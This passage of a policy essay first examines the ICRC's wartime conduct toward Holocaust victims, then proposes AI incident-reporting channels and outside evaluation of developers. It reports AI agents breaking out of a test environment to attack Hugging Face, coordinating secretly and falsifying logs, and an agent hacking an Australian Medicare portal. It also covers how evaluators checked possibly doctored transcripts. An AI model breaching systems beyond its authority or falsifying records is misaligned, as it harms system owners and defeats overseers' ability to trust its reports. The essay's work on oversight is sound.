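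The food was meant to supplement the rations of reasonably healthy soldiers, and was so rich that it killed some of the weakest inmates.

Most of the murdered Jews could not have received a parcel. The SS killed people at Treblinka, Sobibor and Belzec soon after their trains arrived, before anyone could have learned an address for them.

### Rossel at Theresienstadt and Auschwitz

The blockade authorities would not let in more food until delegates had visited the camps, so the ICRC had a practical reason to accept almost any visit Germany offered. Germany offered Theresienstadt, a ghetto in occupied Czechoslovakia where it held elderly and well-known Jews, among others. It later sent many of them to Auschwitz.

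Maurice Rossel, a Swiss doctor working for the ICRC, visited the Theresienstadt ghetto on 23 June 1944 with two representatives of the Danish government. The SS had prepared flowers, an orchestra and a café for the visit. SS officers escorted him through the ghetto, and he could not talk to the Jews who lived there or enter the fortress. He wrote a favourable report that expressed no doubt about what the SS had shown him.

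Pictet defended Rossel by saying that he had honestly described what he saw and had not been fooled, and that the ICRC had left the report in a drawer and never sent it to anyone. Farré, however, repeats the charge that Nazi propagandists used both the visit and the report. Even if the report stayed in Geneva, Germany could still say that the Red Cross had been to Theresienstadt. And a truthful description of a staged scene is misleading if it leaves out the staging. Rossel could have written that he had not been able to speak to any inmate alone, and readers would have understood that the visit was staged.

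When Lanzmann interviewed him in 1979, Rossel stood by his report and complained that no Jew had come forward to tell him the place was a farce. But SS officers were watching the inmates, who could easily have been killed for warning him.

On 27 September 1944 Rossel went to Auschwitz, where by his own account he spoke to the commandant. He was not allowed inside the camp. Lipstadt faults him for going on to Theresienstadt without alarm after being turned away from Auschwitz, but by the ICRC's dates he visited Theresienstadt first.

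### Delegates who protected people

The ICRC's delegates had more success in countries allied to Germany, whose governments still made some of their own decisions. The most effective delegate was Friedrich Born, who arrived in Budapest on 17 May 1944. The SS had begun deporting Jews from the Hungarian provinces two days earlier, and Born could not stop it from sending almost all of them to Auschwitz by 7 July.

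That month the Hungarian government let him give Jews in Budapest certificates saying that they had immigration papers for Latin American countries. The holders couldn't get to Latin America, but the certificates gave them some protection. He set up around 60 children's homes for 7,000 to 8,000 Jewish children and put Jewish hospitals, shelters and community kitchens under ICRC protection. He took on about 3,000 volunteers, mostly Jews, and gave them documents that made their position official.

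In October 1944 the Arrow Cross, a Hungarian fascist party, seized power and within days forced more than 50,000 Jews out of Budapest towards Germany. Friedrich Born, the ICRC's delegate in the city, gave some of them food and kept back the last groups, about 7,500 people.

Other delegates worked in Romania, Slovakia and Bulgaria. In Bucharest, Vladimir de Steiger and a colleague named Kolb tried to arrange for Jews to leave for Palestine or Latin America. The plans failed, but the delegates saved some people from deportation. According to Pictet, the ICRC also helped get money to Jews in such countries by breaking currency laws. The Joint Distribution Committee paid money into accounts in Switzerland, and delegates quietly handed out the equivalent in local currency.

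None of these delegates had a treaty to rely on. Born relied mainly on official-looking papers and a Red Cross sign on a door, which worked only while the authorities chose to respect them. His results are strong evidence that the ICRC could have done more in other satellite states, though not that the same methods would have worked in Germany or Poland.

### The last weeks of the war

On 12 March 1945, at an inn near the Swiss border, Burckhardt met Ernst Kaltenbrunner, who ran the Reich's security police and the camps for Himmler. Kaltenbrunner apparently agreed that delegates could enter the camps if they stayed until the Allies came. Most commandants still kept the delegates out for weeks.

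The ICRC hurriedly hired about a dozen extra delegates and trained them for eight days. One of them, Jean-Louis Barth, took a food convoy towards the Flossenbürg camp. He spent three days covering 450 kilometres, met drunken guards at the gate, and went home without getting in.

Several delegates did get into camps. Paul Dunant took charge of Theresienstadt as the Germans left, and Victor Maurer helped hand over Dachau to the Americans. According to the ICRC's website, Louis Haefliger persuaded the commandant of Mauthausen not to blow up an underground factory with the inmates inside, a plan that put about 40,000 people in danger. Farré is more cautious, because an SS officer also claimed to have prevented the explosion. Haefliger said the ICRC then forced him to resign for calling in American troops. Its president rehabilitated him in 1990.

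The ICRC's trucks also brought out survivors, including 299 French women and one Polish woman from Ravensbrück who were exchanged for 454 German civilians held in France. In all, the ICRC moved about 6,100 people, compared with about 17,000 for the Swedish Red Cross. Swiss officials kept one convoy from Mauthausen at the border overnight, and the survivors slept on the road without blankets or food.

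### Whether an appeal would have helped

Pictet told Lanzmann that the Committee saw the benefits of an appeal as hypothetical, while its work for prisoners of war was real and worth billions of francs. He had wanted the appeal himself but accepted the decision as a considered one. Cornelio Sommaruga, the ICRC's president in 1988, likewise doubted that an appeal would have done much good and thought it might have made matters worse.

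An appeal is very unlikely to have stopped Hitler. The Allies publicly denounced the extermination in December 1942, and Germany continued it. The text the Committee rejected was also vaguer than the Allied declaration. A plain statement about the murder of the Jews might have done more, especially outside Germany. Officials in Budapest or Bucharest could dismiss an Allied declaration as enemy propaganda, but would have found it harder to dismiss one from the Red Cross. Some Jews who heard it might also have understood what the trains were for and tried to hide.

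The danger to prisoners of war was more serious than critics sometimes allow. Germany had reasons to keep to the Convention, since it cared about its own captured soldiers and the parcels reduced the amount of food it had to give prisoners. But in October 1942 Britain held far fewer Germans than it would a year later, and France held none, while more than a million Frenchmen were in German camps. Members of the Committee could reasonably fear for the prisoners. With hindsight the fear looks exaggerated, because Germany kept to the Convention with the Western Allies until the end of the war, even after they publicly accused it. It might still have expelled the delegates without renouncing the treaty.

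The ICRC's concern for prisoners of war is a weaker excuse for its silence because it did not defend all of them. In 1940 Germany removed thousands of Polish Jewish soldiers from its prisoner-of-war camps, and it later murdered them or worked them to death. It also separated French Jewish prisoners from their comrades and sent them to military hospitals on the Eastern Front. The ICRC did not protest in either case.

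Jean-Claude Favez, the historian who studied the ICRC's files, concluded that it "really should have spoken out". Riegner agreed, arguing that the ICRC ought to have condemned the crime in 1942 whether or not this would have succeeded. His argument is about duty, so evidence about the likely effects of an appeal can't refute it. *The Nazi genocide and other persecutions* (2006), a statement by the ICRC's Assembly, makes a more practical argument, that if nobody protests against atrocities, even in private, people may eventually stop believing in the values behind the law of war.

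Lipstadt goes further and calls the ICRC an "enabler" whose silence signaled to Germany that it could continue. The evidence for this is weaker. Her best example is the pogrom of November 1938, when foreign outrage led Germany to stop attacking Jews so publicly. But, as she says herself, the persecution continued behind closed doors and became far worse, so the protest changed the Nazis' methods but not their aim.

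The ICRC had no real access to the Jews in the camps, so its silence could not preserve any. By keeping quiet about them, the Committee was in effect protecting a different group of victims.

 The Committee was in effect protecting one group of victims by keeping quiet about another.

### Timid diplomacy and poor relief work

Bugnion thinks the weakness of the ICRC's private efforts was a worse failing than its public silence. In his view, once it had decided against an appeal, it should have made its usual confidential representations as forcefully as it could. Instead it left the work to delegates, who had no access to Germany's leaders. As Favez had already pointed out, nobody at the ICRC wrote a letter of protest to Hitler or Himmler, and neither Huber nor Burckhardt went to Berlin. High-level approaches began only in the summer and autumn of 1944.

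Events in Hungary support this criticism. In early July 1944 Hungary's regent, Admiral Miklós Horthy, halted the deportations after appeals from the Pope, President Roosevelt and the King of Sweden, among others. By then the SS had deported the Jews of the provinces, but most of the Jews of Budapest were still there, and Born was able to protect some of them. Similar pressure on Germany's allies in 1942 or 1943 might also have saved people, but pressure on Germany itself would probably have failed. Himmler did make concessions to Count Folke Bernadotte of the Swedish Red Cross, but that was in 1945, when Himmler was trying to save himself.

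Bugnion was an ICRC official, and his judgement is convenient for the ICRC in that it blames how the ICRC used confidentiality rather than confidentiality itself. It is still the most convincing of the criticisms. The ICRC's main excuse for silence hardly applies to a private visit by Huber, which would have risked much less than a public appeal.

Farré thinks the debate over the ICRC's silence has obscured failures in its relief work. He argues that the ICRC had no plan for helping camp inmates, followed the requests of the Allied governments that supplied the food and trucks, and reused methods designed for prisoners of war. The unsuitable parcels and the delegates with eight days' training support his account.

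Better relief work would mainly have helped people the Nazis had not yet chosen to kill, such as French and Norwegian resistance members, and could have done little for Jews on their way to Treblinka. The relief work is also hard to separate from the ICRC's silence, because the same fear of annoying Germany held back both. But Farré is right that an eloquent appeal in 1942 would not have made the ICRC better prepared for the camps in 1945.

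### Acknowledgements and reforms

The ICRC commissioned Favez's study and gave him free access to its archives. When he published it in 1988, Sommaruga thanked him but thought he had paid too little attention to the delegates in the field and to the ICRC's many other tasks. Sommaruga also admitted that the ICRC had been slow to see how exceptional the killing was.

The ICRC went a little further in a statement to the *Jerusalem Post*, which JTA reported. Its director general, Jacques Moreillon, wrote that the ICRC could probably have saved more Jews in countries such as Hungary and Romania, where the Nazis did not have complete control. He also said it should have pressed the Allies and neutral countries, particularly Switzerland, to admit more refugees. But he maintained that its information in October 1942 had been "mostly indirect and incomplete", which is hard to reconcile with Bugnion's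 later account.

In 1995 ICRC president Cornelio Sommaruga attended the ceremony marking 50 years since the liberation of Auschwitz and publicly regretted the organization's mistakes. He called its silence a moral defeat. In October 1997 the ICRC gave copies of about 60,000 pages of its wartime files to Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, and the ICRC's head of archives described the organization's silence as a moral failure.

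Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, gave the bluntest account at the 2015 Geneva meeting. He said the ICRC had "lost its moral compass" and had treated Nazi Germany as a normal state that sometimes broke the law, when Germany had rejected the basic idea that war has humane limits. But he warned that speaking out does not always bring influence, and asked who should speak, to whom and about what. Lipstadt criticized the ICRC but said no other institution that had failed the victims had been so open about its failure.

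The most important of the postwar reforms Bugnion lists is the Fourth Geneva Convention, the 1949 treaty on civilians. It would have covered Jews in occupied countries such as Poland and the Netherlands, though it does much less for people whose own government persecutes them.

The Red Cross Movement adopted a declaration of Fundamental Principles, partly to prevent a repeat of what had happened in the German Red Cross. The ICRC changed its relationship with Switzerland to secure its independence. In 1955 it took over the International Tracing Service, which kept the records of the concentration camps and helped families learn what had happened to relatives. After Favez's study, it opened files more than 50 years old to other historians.

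No reform on Bugnion's list deals directly with the failing he considers the worst. A treaty that gives delegates the right to enter a camp can't make an ICRC president travel to an unfriendly capital and insist on that right. The ICRC's leaders have since done this more readily, during the Iran-Iraq war and over Ukraine.

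## Reporting AI incidents between rival governments

If rival governments ever share information about dangerous AI systems, they will probably start with something like prisoner lists, which governments lost little by sharing and which mattered a great deal to the other side.

Such facts are most likely to come from AI incidents, events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm, or acted outside its authorised limits. Several incidents in 2026 involved agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps on their own, for example by searching websites and running programs.

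### What could take the place of a prisoner list

An AI agent that has broken into a foreign computer is the closest match to a captured soldier. The developer has records of where the agent went and what it did, but the computer's owner may have noticed nothing, or may have seen an intruder without knowing whose it was. Most of what the owner needs to know is about its own machine, such as which server the agent entered, when, and what it read or changed. A prisoner list likewise gave a government information about its own soldiers.

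Reporting an AI incident may also protect the sender from retaliation, a benefit that a captor did not get. A government that finds a foreign intruder in the computer systems of a port or hospital will suspect a hostile state and may strike back. If the intruder was a runaway AI agent, the developer's government has good reason to explain this quickly, even if it never gets a similar notice in return. The other government may not believe the explanation, since a state that had ordered the attack would say the same.

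The main weakness of the comparison is that capturing soldiers is lawful, while breaking into a server is embarrassing and may be a crime. Developers will often have something to hide, and captors with something to hide have always sent the worst prisoner lists.

Stolen model weights are harder to report. Weights are the numbers a developer obtains by training a model, and a thief who has them and enough computers can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Other governments would want to know about a theft, because criminals might use the model against their banks or power stations. But a rival reading the notice would learn that a valuable copy was outside the developer's control and whose defences had failed. Investigators might not identify the thief for weeks, and the rival's intelligence service would be an obvious suspect. Governments would probably send such a notice only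 after the weights were circulating.

If an AI agent disobeys its testers but stays inside the laboratory, no foreign government urgently needs to know. A useful report would have to describe the test and what the model could do, which is the information a rival would most want. Developers could still learn from one another's near misses, but specialists could exchange those lessons slowly, after removing the sensitive details. If the agent escapes into someone else's system, the owner needs to know at once.

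### The attack on Hugging Face

According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, AI agents built by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke out of a closed test environment in July 2026 and into the working systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. They also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

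The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on the 16th. OpenAI found only on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Both companies are American, so no government had to convince a foreign one that the attack was an accident. If the target had been a Chinese company, its engineers would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders covering their tracks, and the Chinese government would have had good reason to suspect an American intelligence agency. The US government could not have given the true explanation for at least four days, because the developer did not yet know it.

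A way for the victim to make enquiries would have helped in those four days. During the First World War, the Agency received enquiries from families as well as lists of prisoners from their captors. Similarly, a company that had suffered an unexplained intrusion could send the times and network addresses to an office that passed them to every large developer. One of those developers might then check its logs sooner than it otherwise would.

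### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia a month earlier took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

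OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of past activity that covered billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

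OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to report it, and the government took nine more to tell its own leaders, 92 days in all. OpenAI attributed its 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts". A legal deadline could have removed most of those days, and a properly staffed address for reports could have removed most of the last nine. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, more than half of the total, because OpenAI didn't yet know about the breach.

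Australia and the United States are close allies, so distrust between governments does not explain any of this. There was no duty to report, and no office expecting a report.

OpenAI explained in the email that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or kept access to the server, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. With a few changes, the email could have served as a template for such reports.

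Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September and complained about the late notice, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). On 10 November he accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid government review. He presented mandatory reporting as settled, but the recommendation asks the government only to "consider" it, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they can currently choose whether to notify anyone.

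### The channel between Washington and Beijing

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold government talks on AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke at the time of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. In September he proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he made the offer to Chinese officials in Manhattan and that it left out the dispute over American chip export controls.

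On 25 September, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

By November the dialogue existed, but Bessent still described the channel as one the two countries were establishing. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report, says he also expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

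Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions by AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI chips and China had threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The summit still went ahead, and the Chinese account of it included a promise of more cooperation on AI. This is mildly encouraging for the channel, though both leaders were also trying hard to protect a trade truce.

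Each government also needs to hear about incidents at home before it can report them abroad. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both would have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents before agreeing on a threshold for telling the other country. He thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's trigger but would fall outside the kind of harm Chan described.

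### Proposals for a standing dialogue

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, has published two related proposals. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a permanent forum with four tasks:

- agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents;
- exchange information routinely, including on each country's own rules;
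- set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
- consult after an incident and review what happened.

A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. This arrangement would follow the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks if meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides see some value in attending.

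In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh propose a voluntary notification channel that would carry only technical facts. It would exclude intelligence, arguments over blame, and attacks that one side attributes to the other's government. They favour civilian hosts because a political crisis is more likely to interrupt contact between armed forces. The US State Department might lead for the American side, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers. The Chinese foreign ministry might work with the Cyberspace Administration, China's leading AI regulator.

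They define an incident as a sudden event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. The Medicare breach would probably not qualify, since Albanese called it minor, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. A high threshold spares ministers from false alarms, but it would leave the channel idle most of the time, and officials who have never used a procedure tend to use it badly. Elmgren and Koh want routine exchanges between emergencies for this reason. Minor intrusions would give officials real cases to discuss in those exchanges, much as the Agency's clerks got constant practice because captors listed privates as well as generals.

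Some in China seem to agree on the subjects. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, suggests that the dialogue could cover misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems and wider risks to society. The first two are also on the IAPS list.

It is less clear that the right officials will take part. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both countries the people who know how to test advanced models often lack authority, and the people with authority lack that expertise. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier efforts turned into exchanges of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues.

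### What rivals can safely tell each other

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks of rivals cooperating on research. Joint work might make dangerous AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or let a hostile partner do harm, for instance by hiding a weakness in shared software. The paper finds that research on shared protocols and on ways to verify facts about AI systems may suit rivals well.

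Two historical examples apply to incident reports. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let one another fly unarmed aircraft over their territory, but only with sensors whose type and resolution the parties had agreed on. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before take-off.

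Similarly, an agreed form could limit what an incident report reveals. The sender would know in advance which questions it had to answer, and the receiver could not use an emergency to ask for more.

### A direct channel or a neutral register

A direct channel is faster and simpler. Two governments can agree on a form more easily than twenty can, their technicians can question each other directly, and neither government has to trust a third party with its secrets. The Medicare agent did its damage in about an hour, and an agent moving through a hospital network might do far worse in that time. A family could still use news of a prisoner that came weeks late, but a warning about an AI incident loses most of its value within a day.

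The disadvantage of hotlines is that governments stop answering them when relations are bad. According to Elmgren and Koh, calls on the hotline between Washington and Beijing went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. A separate defence line requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and China did not use it during the dispute over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 or the balloon incident of 2023. In those crises each side needed an explanation from the other, and an AI incident could easily cause a similar crisis.

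Both IAPS proposals are for two governments without an intermediary, so the case for a neutral register has to rest on the ICRC's experience. The register described here is a sketch, not an existing plan. It would be an office outside both countries that receives incident reports from governments or developers and enquiries from victims, compares the two, and passes on what each side needs.

Russia still sends names to the ICRC while keeping ICRC delegates out, which suggests that an intermediary can keep some information moving after relations collapse. A register could also serve countries that have no hotline to Washington or Beijing. As in 1914, each government would need only one connection, though a register used only by the United States and China would save none.

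A government could use the direct line for an agent that was still active, and send the register a written report within a day or two. If nobody answered the line, the register would be the only way left to report the incident.

### An invented report

In this imaginary example, a developer in country A discovers on 4 May that one of its agents has entered a computer belonging to a port in country B. The developer files this report.

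| Field | Invented entry | Why the register asks |
|---|---|---|
| Reference number | 0031 | Both sides can refer to the same event |
| Sender | A developer in country A; only the register has the name | Staff can go back with questions |
| System entered | The port's booking server, with its network address | Country B has to find the machine |
| Time | 2 May, 03:10 to 05:40, universal time | Staff can match it with an enquiry |
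| Way in | A maintenance account that still had its factory password | The port can close the gap |
| What the agent did | Read sailing schedules, created one file, deleted nothing | The port knows what to check and repair |
| Current state | The developer stopped the agent on 4 May at 09:00 | Country B knows whether to expect more |
| Intention | Nobody instructed the agent to enter the server | Country B is less likely to see an attack |
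| Help offered | Records of the agent's activity during those hours | The port can test the account it has received |

The form leaves out the model's name, how the developer trained it, and what task it was doing, because Country B can repair its server without this information.

The port had found a strange file on 3 May, and country B had sent the register an enquiry with the server's address. When the report arrives, staff match its address and time to the enquiry and send report 0031 to country B. The port's technicians identify the file and change the password.

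The port's staff also notice that someone used the same account on 28 April, which the report doesn't mention. The register forwards their question about this without naming them, and the developer answers that none of its agents was active on that server that day. If this is true, the port has had a second intruder, perhaps a criminal or a spy, whose activity it might otherwise have blamed on the agent. The register can't check the answer, because the evidence is in the developer's records and only an inspector with access to them could confirm it.

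### Objections to a register

The most serious objection is that reports would reveal what a developer's models can do. In the invented case, the agent used a factory password, so the report reveals little about its abilities. But the real Medicare email described a model that found its own way to run instructions on a government server. A rival that read fifty such reports could form a good idea of how well unreleased American models hack. Leaving out the model's name would help somewhat, but the details the victim needs to fix the security flaw often also show the agent's skill.

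Those details are also useful to attackers. If an agent has found an unknown flaw in widely used software, reporting it to a rival government helps that government's hackers attack everyone who has not yet fixed it. Prisoner lists carried no such risk. A sensible register would tell the software's maker first and, until a fix was ready, send the foreign government only the address, the time and a means of protection. This would be somewhat slower, and country B might reasonably resent not getting all the details.

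Developers may fear punishment for what they report. Australia is considering making it a criminal offence to fail to prevent harm by an AI system. The Australian Federal Police said it had not begun investigating OpenAI because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics, which reposts other outlets' news. That gives company lawyers a reason to delay formal reports. The same article suggests that companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. This is a reasonable compromise if "promptly" means within days, not months.

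A neutral register could offer something closer to the ICRC's privilege of non-disclosure. But the port in the example might want compensation and may have no evidence except the report, whereas a former prisoner can testify himself. The register could settle this by promising confidentiality only to developers that agree to pay for the damage. A developer would also need its own government's permission to tell a foreign government about weaknesses in its systems, and it could not count on getting that permission in a period of chip controls.

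A central register would also attract intruders, as the ICRC's servers did in 2022. Intelligence services would want its records of recent break-ins, some of them through flaws still unrepaired. According to Triolo, cited by VOA, even a direct channel's durability would depend on how it protected sensitive information.

Keeping entries as brief as the Agency's index cards would greatly reduce what a thief could get. An AI register could hold only the address, the time, the reference number and a contact, plus a description of the flaw until the owner fixed it. The detailed records would stay with the developer, which could then alter or lose the only full account of its own failure. To make alterations detectable, the register could also keep a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the records that would no longer match if anyone changed them. The fingerprint would not reveal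 a record that was false from the start.

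## Outside inspection of AI developers

To check a developer's report of an AI incident, someone has to go into the company and read its records, much as a Red Cross delegate visits a camp that has already sent in its list of prisoners. Outside organisations that do this work are called evaluators.

Until recently, evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Nearly all the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Red Cross delegates face a similar problem when guards mistreat prisoners who have not yet reached a permanent camp.

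### Evaluators inside the companies

After the attack, OpenAI let in two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, for six days over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about the agents' conduct. The questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The three investigators took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data.

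The UK AI Security Institute is a government evaluator. It tests advanced models, often before release, but it has no legal power to demand them and depends on agreements with developers. Bucknall and colleagues cite its joint testing exercise with its American counterpart as an example of collaboration between states. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the American government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026).

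In September Anthropic promised to give embedded outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 29 September both companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement in which AI companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see and what reaches the public.

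Anthropic was the first to start, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work there. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November, and said these would help it keep its commitments under the accord. At OpenAI, the same people therefore serve as the accord's auditors and the embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of what Altman promised.

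The table sets three of these arrangements beside a visit to a prisoner-of-war camp.

| | ICRC camp visit | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the visitors may examine | Every prisoner and every part of the camp | Agents' behaviour between set dates | Most of what Anthropic's own risk staff can see, but not model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods |
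| Records | A full list of prisoners | About 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied | Internal systems, except customer data and legally privileged files | Selected data, which OpenAI may withhold on certain grounds |
| Private talks | With prisoners the delegates choose | Nine researchers, at the evaluators' request | Anthropic promised access to staff | With staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Return | As often as necessary | Twice, by invitation | A continuing presence in the office | Four months |
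| Publication | Normally none | Public report, after OpenAI's redactions | Public report, with narrow redactions that METR may dispute | Two public reports, with redactions |

### How the access compares with a camp visit

The evaluators from METR and Redwood could not run the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. They could read what the agents had written while working, but they couldn't put the model in a similar situation to see whether it behaved that way again. According to The Decoder, METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. The Decoder also reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results.

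The records were better, but only because the evaluators checked them. On the first visit OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts, each a log of one agent's reasoning and actions, and then some 200 more. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit the evaluators took a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' message board and tried to find which agents had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the evaluators could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and found that the transcripts it had supplied covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, picked with a simple search that the evaluators could follow. In a new sample of 100 messages, the evaluators traced 93 to the exact action and probably another six to an agent in the set.

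ICRC delegates do something similar when they ask prisoners to name men missing from a captor's list. Both checks need a second source that the inspected party did not select for the purpose. The evaluators had the message board, and without it they could have written a confident report based on less than a third of the evidence.

Wijk and colleagues also had to consider that the agents might have falsified the records. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as though it had run a different command. These were small, obvious experiments, but the agents later gained control of some of OpenAI's systems, before OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. Because of this, Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out that some entries had changed, though they think it unlikely.

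The evaluators could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they used AI agents to search them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 per cent of the attackers. The evaluators found that it often accepted the attackers' view of what they were doing, and they could not rule out that it lied. An ICRC delegate without an interpreter sometimes takes the same kind of risk by relying on another prisoner to interpret. With more time, the evaluators could have used another company's model if OpenAI had given it access to the records.

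The new arrangements differ most from a camp visit in how they treat private conversations. In a camp, the prisoner decides whether delegates may use what he says. Apollo Research may not publish anything it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo may suggest names. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, OpenAI must be told before they have a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The company would therefore know that an engineer had approached the evaluators before she could describe a suspected cover-up to them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale,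 complained that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Evaluators may ask to speak to people OpenAI has not approved in advance.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for requiring confirmation, since an employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. The ICRC handles this by comparing several prisoners' accounts. An evaluator could do the same if it could speak to enough people.

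Under their agreements with OpenAI, Apollo's six evaluators have four months, and Transluce has six weeks to review the company's tests of how its models behave, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Neither has an open-ended right to return, so an employee who criticises the company in the last week cannot count on anyone coming back to check whether she still has her job.

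### Publishing what they find

The evaluators can publish much more freely than the ICRC allows itself to, though they have less freedom to inspect. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could say. Anthropic later accepted that it cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly question these without revealing what they cover. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need the company's approval to publish.

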